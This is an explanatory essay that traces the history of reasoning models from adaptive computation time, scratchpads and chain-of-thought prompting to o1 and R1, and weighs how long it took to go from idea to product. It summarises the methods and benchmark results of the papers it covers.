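# From Chain-of-Thought Prompting to Trained Reasoning Models: Measuring the Time from Idea to Product

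## What a reasoning model is and which dates matter

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that an ordinary large language model solves more word problems when the prompt includes a few examples with the steps written out. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason this way, in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. The usual estimate of about two years from idea to product depends on which events count as the idea and the product, and both choices are debatable.

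### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the program picks a token that means "stop". With random draws, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

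Once the model writes a token, it stays in the text, and the model reads all the text so far when it computes the next one. The text can therefore hold intermediate results. If the answer to a sum has to be the next token, the model has only one pass through its calculations to reach it. If it writes a partial result first, each extra token gives it another pass, and it can read the partial result as it continues. Wei and colleagues list this as one attraction of a chain of thought, since problems that need more steps can get more computation.

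Developers first train a model only to continue text. They run it over an enormous body of writing and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give a higher probability to the token that really came next. The result is called a base model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a study of R1's written reasoning, reports that R1's base model has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A base model has learned a lot of arithmetic, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given a school problem, it may write another problem instead, because worksheets often list one problem after another. According to the Interconnects newsletter article *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), most base models tend to ramble and never reach a stop marker. Developers usually fix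 this by fine-tuning, which means further training on example answers.

Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on its own attempts. Developers have the model answer the same question many times, score each attempt, and adjust the parameters to make the token choices in high-scoring attempts more probable. For reasoning models, a program does most of the scoring by comparing the final number with the known answer or running the model's code against tests. This kind of score is called a verifiable reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using sixteen attempts per question. If four of the sixteen end in the right number, training makes whatever those four contain a little more likely, including the wording of their intermediate steps, although nobody has marked the steps or written a sample solution. Unlike fine-tuning on human examples, which passes on only the working that people wrote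 down, reinforcement learning can also strengthen a habit nobody demonstrated, such as rereading the question, because attempts with that habit are right more often.

### One problem, three answers

Wei and colleagues illustrate their method by asking how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Their prompt, the text that the user supplies, opens with a solved question about a man who buys cans of tennis balls, to show the model what form its answer should take.

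In the direct case, the prompt gives only the answer, 11, to the tennis-ball question. The model then answers the cafeteria question with only a number, 27. That answer is wrong, and the output doesn't show how the model got it.

For the prompted case, Wei and colleagues add the working to the tennis-ball example: 5 balls to start with, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model now writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9. This method, called chain-of-thought prompting, changes only the request. A second group found in 2022 that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could be enough, without any examples.

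A trained reasoning model needs neither the example nor the instruction, and it can go back and correct earlier steps. Here is an invented chain of thought for the same problem, with a deliberate mistake: *23 − 20 − 6 = −3. A cafeteria cannot have −3 apples. Wait, the 6 were bought, so they should be added. 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9. Check backwards: 9 − 6 + 20 = 23.* The model then gives the answer, 9. The wrong line stays in the text, and later lines correct it.

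Marjanović and colleagues print R1's complete response to an easy problem, which asks how many bolts in total a robe needs if it takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as much white. R1 gets 3 in its first pass, then goes over the problem three more times, checking whether "half that much" might refer to something other than the blue fiber, and gets 3 each time. They call this repeated reconsideration *rumination*. Here it only uses up tokens, but they also show a chain in which checking led to wrong answers. Asked in how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them must sit together, R1 soon found the correct 720, but in later passes also derived 240 and 480.

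Genuine restarts do occur. DeepSeek's researchers print part of a chain in which an early version of their model, working on an algebra problem, breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment" and goes back to the original equation. OpenAI claims in its o1 announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), that its model also "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes". Outsiders have less evidence for this claim, because OpenAI published a handful of sample chains and otherwise gives users only a summary.

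Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning Era*, a survey of this work, turn the contrast between the prompted and the trained case into a definition. They treat a chain of thought as a sequence of steps *n*₁, *n*₂, … *n*ₖ. In a short chain, three conditions hold:

- *k* stays below a low limit, *B*ₛ.
- Each step leads only to the one after it.
- No step occurs twice.

A long chain relaxes all three. Its limit, *B*ₗ, is far higher, one step may branch into several alternatives, and the chain may return to an earlier step to revise it. The robe transcript fits this definition well, although its returns to earlier steps accomplish nothing. But the definition covers only the form of the text, whereas a reasoning model is one that learned in training to write such chains. This affects the timing, because the idea that written steps help is older than the idea that developers can reward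 a model for steps that end in right answers.

### Four kinds of date

A lag is the time between two events, and it means little until someone has named both. Four kinds of event are candidates:

- **First statement of the idea.** The earliest public description that another researcher could have acted on.
- **First convincing demonstration.** The earliest result that persuaded researchers outside the original team that the method works on problems they cared about.
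- **First product.** The day on which people outside the developer could use the thing.
- **Wide use.** The point at which uptake passes a stated level on a stated measure, such as users, tokens or spending.

Four dates give six possible intervals. The usual figure of "about two years" measures the time from a demonstration, the prompting papers of 2022, to a product, o1. It leaves out whatever came before 2022 and ends on the day customers could first use o1.

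Each date is open to question. Wei and colleagues themselves credit a 2017 paper by Ling and colleagues with training a model from scratch to write intermediate steps in ordinary language. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), an earlier survey, lists scratchpads, where a model learns to write intermediate work before answering, as older than chain-of-thought prompting. Chen and colleagues go further and argue that long chains, branching and self-correction developed separately and merged gradually, with o1 and R1 as late stages. If they are right, choosing a single "first statement" is partly a matter of convention. The date of a convincing demonstration depends on whom it has to convince. The product date is also ambiguous, because on 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it described as an early version of o1.

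Wide use is the hardest of the four to date. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on a paper with Sayash Kapoor, compares a survey figure of 40% of American adults using generative AI with an estimate that this use takes up 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Both numbers can be accurate, but they give opposite impressions of how far the technology has spread. Narayanan divides the path into methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. He measures methods with benchmarks, products with studies of how much a tool helps its users, early adoption with surveys, and adaptation with economic indicators. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also gives the move from a solidly engineered product to mass adoption its own time scale. The four dates above separate the stages in a similar way, but they split Narayanan's methods stage into a statement and a demonstration, because in this case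 those two may be years apart.

### The argument from historical lags

The length of the lag between idea and product matters because people use it to forecast. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* uses the term transformative AI for a point such as AI having made half of all people permanently unemployable, or having doubled the world's rate of technological progress. One argument that this point is far off is that AI ideas have typically needed decades to become mature technology, and transformative AI will need ideas that are still immature or that nobody has had yet. It is therefore probably decades away, even if research goes well. This argument holds only if whatever slowed the earlier ideas still operates. Reasoning models are the most recent large case to test this against, and they went from prompting trick to commercial product in public view.

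The best-known figures for the earlier gaps come from *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an Edge essay by Alexander Wissner-Gross. For six celebrated AI advances, he calculated how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time.

| Advance | Year | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
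| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation into English | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins at *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet classifies objects at near-human level | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games | 2015 | 23 | 2 |

At the time of the breakthroughs, the algorithms were on average about eighteen years old and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross concluded that a lack of data had held the algorithms back and that the right datasets might bring breakthroughs far sooner, a more optimistic reading than the eighteen-year average first suggests. He also suggested that the algorithms and hardware needed to pass the Turing test might already exist.

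Wissner-Gross's figures also measure something narrower than the argument needs. Most of his six end points are contests or test scores, so his eighteen years run from the statement of an idea to a convincing demonstration. Narayanan's slides put AI's transformative effects "over decades", but that delay comes largely after the demonstration, as products, habits, organisations and laws change. Citing both in support of "decades" therefore combines two different intervals. Wissner-Gross also uses early start points. He counts from the publication of an algorithm if the winning system used some variant of it, so he dates the Atari program back twenty-three years to Q-learning, an early reinforcement learning method. By the same rule, reasoning models, whose training also descends from older reinforcement learning, would have a start date well before 2022 and a much longer lag. Six famous successes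 are also a small sample, and they leave out ideas that caught on quickly without making headlines.

The comparison does have one merit as a benchmark. KDnuggets' *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), a summary of the essay, appeared in May 2016, so its author cannot have fitted the pattern to reasoning models. Five entries cover the period from then to R1:

- **2016:** KDnuggets summarizes Wissner-Gross's comparison of algorithm and dataset ages.
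- **2017:** Ling and colleagues train a model from scratch to write intermediate steps in ordinary language.
- **2022:** Wei and colleagues publish chain-of-thought prompting in January.
- **2024:** OpenAI releases o1-preview on 12 September.
- **2025:** DeepSeek releases R1 on 20 January, with parameters that anyone may download.

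## Choosing a start date: work before 2022

A reasoning model combines three ideas: varying the amount of computation by question, writing out steps as text, and learning from its own scored attempts. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers worked on each idea, mostly in separate papers with different aims. Several of these papers could be considered the start of reasoning models, and the choice among them moves the start date by more than five years.

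### Adaptive computation time, 2016

A neural network normally does the same amount of arithmetic for every input of a given size. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) aimed to build one that learns how much computation to use for each input. He points out that a question's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. Fermat's conjecture, for example, was written in a margin but took three and a half centuries to prove.

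A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has read. Ordinarily it updates the state once per item. Graves lets it update several times before it moves on, and adds one extra output, the halting unit, which gives a number between 0 and 1 after each update. For step *n* on one item:

*h*ₙ = σ(*W* · *s*ₙ + *b*)

Here *s*ₙ is the state after step *n*, *W* and *b* are parameters that the network learns in training, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network adds these values up and stops at the first step *k* where

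*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₖ ≥ 1 − ε

with ε set to 0.01. Each step before the last has its own *h* as its halting probability. The last step takes whatever remains, *R* = 1 − (*h*₁ + … + *h*ₖ₋₁), so that the probabilities add up to 1. The network's output is the average of its outputs at all the steps, weighted by these probabilities.

In a made-up example, the halting unit gives 0.3, then 0.5, then 0.4. The total is 0.8 after two steps and 1.2 after three, so the network stops at the third step, and the weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

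Left like this, a network tends to use as many steps as it can get, because extra steps reduce its errors. Graves therefore charges for them. Each item costs *k* + *R*, which is 3.2 in the example, and training minimises

*L* + τ*P*

where *L* is the ordinary prediction error, *P* is the sum of these costs over the whole sequence, and τ is the price of a step. A cap, usually 100 steps, guards against very long runs early in training.

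Graves also tried penalizing the expected number of steps, but a footnote explains how this failed. The trained networks set the first halting value just below the threshold, kept the following ones at zero, and stopped much later. This put nearly all the probability on the first step, so the penalty was small. The final step had a tiny weight, but the networks made the numbers from that step large enough to dominate the average.

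With a penalty on total computation, the method worked well on artificial tasks. One task was to judge whether a list of up to 64 marks contained an odd number of 1s. Networks without adaptive computation got almost 40% of these wrong, compared with 50% for guessing, while networks with it got under 5% wrong when the penalty τ was 0.03 or lower. On chains of logical operations, the error fell from about 20% to almost zero. On addition, the networks that used the least computation took roughly one more step for each extra digit. Sorting improved less, from about 12% error to 6%, and the best networks needed about nine times the computation. The only real data was Wikipedia text, where the method barely improved prediction of the next character, although the networks used more steps at the spaces between words and still more at commas and full stops.

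Two later designs applied the method to the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which normally passes text through a fixed stack of layers. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) applies one layer repeatedly and gives every position in the text its own halting unit. On bAbI, twenty sets of questions about very short stories, a standard transformer trained on all twenty together had an average error of 22.1% and failed twelve sets, while the Universal Transformer had an error of 0.29% and failed none. Halting accounted for little of the improvement, since the same design without it had an error of 0.47%. The average number of steps rose with difficulty, from 2.3 for questions that depend on one fact to 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three. On translation, halting made the results slightly worse.

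Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, call Graves's method unstable and too sensitive to the price τ, a weakness that he had conceded himself. They let the network give the probability λₙ of stopping at step *n* if it has not stopped already, so that the overall probability of stopping there is

*p*ₙ = λₙ (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ₋₁)

With the invented numbers from before, the first three steps get probabilities of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.14, and the remaining 0.21 goes to later steps. Instead of penalizing each step, training pulls these probabilities towards a distribution whose average length the researchers choose. The choice matters little. On the odd-or-even task, a network that started from an average of ten steps settled at about three. After training on lists with up to 48 marks, PonderNet was almost perfect on lists with 49 to 96, and nearly doubled its steps to five. Graves's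 method did no better than chance on the longer lists.

*Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) reports that later variants of the Universal Transformer tended to drop adaptive halting, and that interest returned only in 2025 and 2026. The older halting methods have done poorly in recent tests. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a Universal Transformer with Graves's halting barely increased its steps on harder problems. When the task was to tell whether a path joins two points in a network, its accuracy fell to chance once the path was eight links long. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found PonderNet-style halting less accurate and more erratic on binary addition than halting learned by reinforcement learning. Both papers promote rival designs, and researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own, but Graves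 and Banino and colleagues had reported the same instability.

A strong argument for starting with adaptive computation time is that it let a network learn how much to think about each problem and penalized it for thinking longer. But its extra steps are changes to a hidden state that nobody can read, and the network learns from correct answers that researchers supply. Today's reasoning models have no halting unit like the one it used, and they stop when they pick a "stop" token. It is also arguable whether adaptive computation time came first, because Graves points to Schmidhuber's "self-delimiting" networks of 2012, in which a halting neuron ends the computation when its activation crosses a threshold. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) credits Schmidhuber with the proposal and Graves with the groundwork for the modern methods.

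### Written rationales for algebra, 2017

In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with worked explanations, or rationales, and trained a model on them. The model writes the rationale first and then picks an option from A to E. Most earlier systems that produced explanations chose an answer first and then generated a plausible justification for it. Ling and colleagues stress that their model derives its answer from the written steps.

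Their network was small and could not do arithmetic reliably, so they had it write a program that produces the rationale when run. Most of the instructions write a word. Others apply one of 22 operations, such as adding, dividing or counting combinations, and either write the result or keep it in memory. One problem asks for the probability that two cards drawn from a pack are both kings. The model writes the opening words, converts the "52" in the question and the "2" it has just written into numbers, computes that there are 1,326 ways to draw two cards, and puts 1,326 into the sentence. At the end, another operation finds the final value among the options and returns its letter.

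The training examples contained the rationales but not the programs, so during training the learner searched for instructions that reproduced the human rationale one token at a time, using at most one hidden intermediate value per token. Without the rationales as a guide, the search failed because there were too many possible programs.

The model answered 91 of 250 test questions correctly (36.4%). Three versions of a standard network scored between 20.2% and 20.8%, about what guessing would give with five options. Most of the problems the model solved needed only one or two operations, such as working out how many cakes give 120 slices at 10 slices each. Ling and colleagues call longer rationales an unsolved problem.

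If the origin is a machine that solves a problem by writing out its reasoning in ordinary language, this paper has the best claim, and it says that nobody had solved mathematical problems this way before. However, the reasoning steps came from people. The learner tried many candidate programs and kept those that worked, which resembles later training methods, but a program counted as working only if it matched a human's wording. The learner got no credit for reaching the right answer by a different route. The system also solved mostly one-step arithmetic problems, so the paper states the idea more than it convincingly demonstrates it.

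### Learning from search, 2017

In the same month, May 2017, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, described a way for a program to become its own teacher. They call it Expert Iteration and applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to join two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain of stones. It uses a fast neural network, the apprentice, and a slow search through possible continuations, the expert. Each round has four steps:

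1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which supplies board positions.
2. The expert searches from each position, playing out 10,000 simulated continuations, and settles on a move.
3. A new apprentice trains to predict the expert's moves.
4. The new apprentice joins the search and steers it towards promising moves, which makes a stronger expert for the next round.

In the fourth step, the search adds a bonus to its score for each move, equal to *w* · π/(*n* + 1), where π is the probability that the apprentice gives the move, *n* is the number of times the search has already tried it, and *w* is a constant. The bonus shrinks as the search tries the move more often and gathers its own evidence about it. A search guided by an apprentice beat the same search without one in 97% of games, whereas a search without an apprentice won only 56% when given twice as many simulations.

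The program began training with no knowledge of Hex beyond the rules. It won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, the latest tournament champion then available to the public, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex ran ten times as many. Anthony and colleagues note in an appendix that MoHex 2.0, which they could not obtain, was considerably stronger. DeepMind independently developed essentially the same loop for AlphaGo Zero, its Go program of the same year, and used about 100,000 times as much computation in training.

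In Expert Iteration, a system learns to play the game Hex better than any teacher it was given, and its play is scored only by the rules of the game. A program that checks final answers scores a reasoning model in the same way. But unlike a question in words, Hex has a short list of legal moves and a certain winner. The search also ran the same number of simulations for every move, so it did no extra computation on hard positions.

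Another difficulty with using this paper as the origin is that R1's training has no expert search for a second network to imitate. It looks more like REINFORCE, the older method from 1992 that Anthony and colleagues used as their comparison, which makes a network's choices more likely when they lead to a win. If the origin is the idea that a model can learn from its own scored attempts, the start date is 1992 or earlier and has little to do with reasoning models in particular.

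### Users who asked GPT-3 for steps

In mid-2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessors. According to *GPT 3*, an online collection of experiments with the model, users wrote prompts to show it what they wanted instead of training or programming it in the normal way. Some soon found that it did better when asked to work in stages.

*You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion, which means repeatedly splitting the problem into smaller ones of the same kind and passing the parts to separate runs of the model. Its author calls the idea unoriginal but the implementation the first they know of. A comment under the LessWrong version describes it as an early example of inner monologue in language models and links to an April 2026 article on the subject in *The Atlantic*.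 *How to dramatically improve the reasoning ability of GPT-3*, a post by another user, recommends having the model show its work, as a teacher would ask of a student.

The safest date for these discoveries is February 2021, when *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) appeared. It describes prompts that encourage GPT-3 to break a problem into components before giving a verdict, and it lists "serial reasoning" as a keyword. A user's report from 2020 could make the date at most about eight months earlier, when GPT-3 was released.

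This is the same technique as chain-of-thought prompting, a year or more before the paper by Wei and colleagues. But the posts are anecdotes. They show prompts that patient people found to work (in the LessWrong discussion, someone who appears to be the post's author admits to nearly quitting several times), and a reader can't tell how many other prompts failed or how often the successful ones would work on new problems. The posts are good evidence that the idea was in circulation, but they can't be used to estimate reliably how much it helped.

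### Scratchpads, 2021

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, most of them at Google, published the controlled comparison, *Show Your Work*, at the end of 2021. They noted that language models could write a program yet fail to predict its output. They attributed this to the model having to produce the output in one go, with a fixed amount of computation. They left the model's design unchanged and trained it to write out intermediate steps in a scratchpad before the answer. For 29 + 57, the model learns to add 9 and 7, write 6 and carry 1, then add 2, 5 and the carried 1 to get 8, before giving 86.

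"Show Your Work: Scratchpads for Intermediate Computation with Language Models" (2021) trained models of various sizes to add numbers with up to eight digits, then tested them on numbers with up to ten. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned to add. Models without one failed even at the largest size tested, a billion parameters, and failed completely on the nine- and ten-digit numbers. The other tasks were evaluating polynomials, such as −7*x*² + 7*x* + 5 at *x* = 1, and predicting the output of Python programs, with a scratchpad that lists each line as it runs and the value of every variable after it.

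| Task | How the model learned it | Correct, answering directly | Correct, with scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | 4 examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials | Fine-tuning | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Simple artificial programs | 3 examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
| Simple artificial programs | Fine-tuning | 20% | 41.5% |
| Programs written by people | Fine-tuning on 374 tasks | 10.3% | 5.1% |
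| Programs written by people | The same, plus about 17,000 model-written programs | 5.1% | 17.3% |

The 26.5% in the table depends on a relaxed marking rule. The models kept putting the final value under the wrong variable name, so strict marking would have given a score near zero. On programs written by people, the scratchpad at first did worse than answering directly. It did better only after Nye and colleagues had the model write 80 candidate programs for each training task, ran them, and trained it on the records of those runs. With two more sources of data, the score reached 26.6%.

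In an appendix, Nye and colleagues test whether the scratchpad model does better only because it saw more information in training. They took models trained to add with a scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. The earlier training gave no significant benefit, so the gain came from writing the steps down while answering.

The paper's section on future work suggests that a model could learn to use the scratchpad without worked examples, through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers but gives less reward for longer scratchpads. This is the paper's most striking passage for choosing a start date because it recognisably outlines how developers later trained reasoning models. Its length penalty is much like Graves's. The proposal takes up only a few sentences, and the paper reports no experiment on it.

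One argument against treating the scratchpad paper as the origin is that its steps are mechanical. They come from the school method for long addition or from a Python interpreter, and no task involves working out how to approach a problem. Later papers also tend to distinguish scratchpads from chains of thought. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the scratchpad a workspace where later steps store and reuse earlier results, while in a chain of thought the values merely appear one after another. This difference in mechanism looks small, because a language model can reread everything it has written in either case, but the difference in subject matter is more substantial.

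### Three ideas with separate histories

Listing what each work contains shows how separate the three ideas were.

| Work | Date | Computation varies with the problem | Steps written as text | Learns from its own checked attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graves | March 2016 | Yes, learned | No | No |
| Ling and colleagues | May 2017 | Only as rationales vary in length | Yes | No |
| Anthony and colleagues | May 2017 | No | No | Yes |
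| Dehghani and colleagues | July 2018 | Yes, learned | No | No |
| *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* | February 2021 | Only as answers vary in length | Yes | No |
| Banino and colleagues | July 2021 | Yes, learned | No | No |
| Nye and colleagues | December 2021 | Yes, through the scratchpad | Yes | Proposed, not tried |

The first two ideas were easy to combine. Each written token requires another pass through the network, so longer working already means more computation. Once models could write usable steps, they no longer needed special halting machinery for this purpose. Learning from checked attempts is harder to add because it requires problems with answers that a program can check and a model that already gets some of them right.

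Popular histories tend to merge the ideas. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024*, a blog essay, starts in January 2022 with scratchpads as a forerunner, and leaves out Graves, Ling and colleagues, and Expert Iteration. It divides the subject into its own three parts: the ability to reason in several steps, training by reinforcement learning, and the sale of reasoning by the token. That suits a history of the product, but the first part treats thinking for longer and writing the thoughts down as one thing, which leaves no place for a network that only thinks for longer.

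### Which papers were ancestors

Reference lists roughly show which older work later researchers built on and which only seems related in hindsight. Nye and colleagues cite Graves, Universal Transformers and PonderNet, and present the scratchpad as a simpler way to give a transformer adaptive computation time. These papers on halting therefore influenced the scratchpad's aim, but not its method.

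Nye and colleagues do not cite the 2017 paper by Ling and colleagues. The closest link is their polynomial task, which they adapted from *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019). That paper cites Ling and colleagues, but Nye and colleagues took only a type of test question from it, and nothing about written rationales. Wei and colleagues do credit the 2017 paper as a precursor to chain-of-thought prompting.

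Expert Iteration does worse on this test. Neither Nye and colleagues nor Banino and colleagues cite it, and its own references cover games, imitation and search, but no work on writing out reasoning. Judging by the papers up to 2021, readers noticed its resemblance to the later training methods afterwards, and any evidence that it influenced those methods would have to come from the training work that followed.

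The test can miss an influence because people carry ideas between employers without citing them. Łukasz Kaiser co-wrote Universal Transformers at Google Brain in 2018, and by 2021 he had co-written OpenAI's paper on language models that write code. This doesn't prove that the earlier work influenced o1, but the lack of a citation doesn't rule it out.

December 2021 is the most defensible date for the first statement of the idea behind reasoning models. That month, Nye and colleagues described all three parts in one system, in enough detail for another researcher to try it. The main alternative is May 2017, which is right if the idea is writing out the reasoning and the training is a detail. A date of 2016 is hard to defend, because letting a network compute longer in a hidden state does not suggest that words would help. Using the usual January 2022 instead of December 2021 makes almost no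 difference to the lag, whereas using May 2017 adds more than four and a half years.

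## Chain-of-thought prompting: what the 2022 papers showed

The idea was first stated in December 2021, and the first convincing demonstration followed within months. In the first half of 2022, three papers showed, without changing any model's parameters, that large language models could already solve many multi-step problems if the prompt got them to write out the steps.

### Worked examples in the prompt

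Wei and colleagues wanted to avoid the drawbacks of two existing methods. Training a model on written solutions helps, but someone has to write many good ones. Putting a few questions and their answers in the prompt takes little effort, but it worked poorly on problems with several steps. They kept the second method and added the working to each example, so each had a question, a chain of thought and an answer. They wrote eight examples by hand and used the same eight on four sets of maths word problems. For a fifth set, of multiple-choice algebra, they took four examples from its training data. The comparison prompt gave examples with answers only.

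"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" tested chain-of-thought prompting on five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, and Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2. The hardest test was GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems that take several steps.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | GSM8K, answers only | GSM8K, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0% | 2.4% |
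| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| UL2 | 20 | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Codex | not given | 19.7% | 63.1% |

The largest model, PaLM, more than tripled its score with chain-of-thought prompting. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on thousands of solutions and paired with a verifier, a second model trained to judge whether a solution is correct. PaLM beat that score with only eight examples in its prompt, but it also has three times as many parameters as GPT-3. GPT-3 reached 46.9% with chain-of-thought prompting, which is higher than with fine-tuning alone (about a third correct) but lower than with fine-tuning and a verifier.

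Small models did not benefit from chain-of-thought prompting, and most of those under 10 billion parameters got worse. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for a benefit at around 100 billion, although the 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score on GSM8K. They describe the small models' chains of thought as fluent but illogical. Asked how many 6-inch pieces Tracy gets from 4 feet of wire, the 62-billion model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the 540-billion model converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8.

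The gain also depended on the type of problem. On questions that need a single operation, chain-of-thought prompting lowered GPT-3's score slightly, from 90.9% to 88.8%. In a toy task, models had to join the last letters of the words in a name. The prompt's examples used only two-word names, but with chain-of-thought prompting PaLM still got 63% of four-word names right, while it failed when prompted to answer directly.

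Wei and colleagues also read 100 of LaMDA's chains of thought on GSM8K. Of the 50 that ended in the right answer, at most two used faulty reasoning. Of the 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were nearly right, with an arithmetic slip or one missing step, and the other 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence.

### What the steps have to contain

A prompt with steps differs from one without in several ways at once. The model writes an equation, it gets more passes through its calculations, and it may recall useful knowledge while it writes. Wei and colleagues tested each explanation with its own prompt:

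- **Equation only.** The examples give the equation and then the answer, with no sentences.
- **Dots.** The examples replace the working with a row of dots as long as the equation, so that the model gets extra passes but writes nothing useful.
- **Steps after the answer.** The examples give the answer first and the working second, so that the working can't influence the answer.

The table has the results for LaMDA with 137 billion parameters. MAWPS is a collection of mostly easier word problems.

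| Prompt | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 6.5% | 43.2% |
| Equation only | 5.4% | 50.1% |
| Dots | 6.4% | 41.3% |
| Steps after the answer | 6.1% | 43.6% |
| Steps before the answer | 14.3% | 57.9% |

Only reasoning steps written before the answer helped on both GSM8K and the easier problems. Equations alone gave some of the gain on the easier problems, where the question translates directly into an equation. On GSM8K the hard part is working out which equation to write, and writing the steps in sentences seems to help the model do that. LaMDA's GSM8K scores are too low to be strong evidence alone, but PaLM showed much the same pattern.

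The exact wording of the examples mattered less for maths than for some other tasks. Two other co-authors wrote their own chains for the same eight questions, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with them. On a task of tracking whether a coin is heads up after several flips, accuracy was 99.6% with one person's examples and 71.4% with another's. Two co-authors failed to write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that let the model do it perfectly.

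### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima, Gu and colleagues removed the examples from the prompt in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022). They put the sentence "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. Then they gave the model the question and its own working, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the next number it wrote as its answer. They ran most tests on text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

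| Prompt | MultiArith (easier word problems) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |

A one-sentence prompt did far better than eight solved examples without working, and on GSM8K it came within eight points of eight examples with working. This suggests that the examples in the paper by Wei and colleagues mainly showed the model what form an answer should take, and that it could already produce the content. If the examples had taught the model a method, removing them should have eliminated most of the gain.

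Kojima and colleagues then compared sixteen sentences on MultiArith. Several that asked for steps scored above 70%, while "Let's think" alone got 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." got 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, about the same as using no sentence. "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" scored 72.2%. That prompt came from the February 2021 paper *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, which had not measured how well it worked.

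Some of the reported gains are smaller than they look, because the question-only baseline depended on how the researchers extracted the answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the baseline was 12.7%, far below chance, and step-by-step prompting raised it to 54.8%. When the researchers used "The answer is" to extract answers, the baseline rose to 54.3% and the gain disappeared. The same change moved the GSM8K baseline only from 10.4% to 12.5%, so the maths gain remained. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, step-by-step prompting made the score slightly worse.

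"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" also reported that the model sometimes reached the right answer, kept writing, and changed it to a wrong one. R1, released more than two years later after a great deal of training, has the same weakness when it ruminates.

### A vote over several attempts

Both methods so far take one chain per question, in which the program always picks the most probable next token. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, instead drew tokens at random, so that each run could give a different chain. They collected many chains for the same question and took the most common final answer. If the *m* chains end in answers *a*₁, *a*₂, … *a*ₘ, the method chooses

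the answer *a* that maximises Σᵢ 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*)

where 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*) is 1 if chain *i* ended in *a* and 0 if it didn't. In other words, it counts votes and ignores the working.

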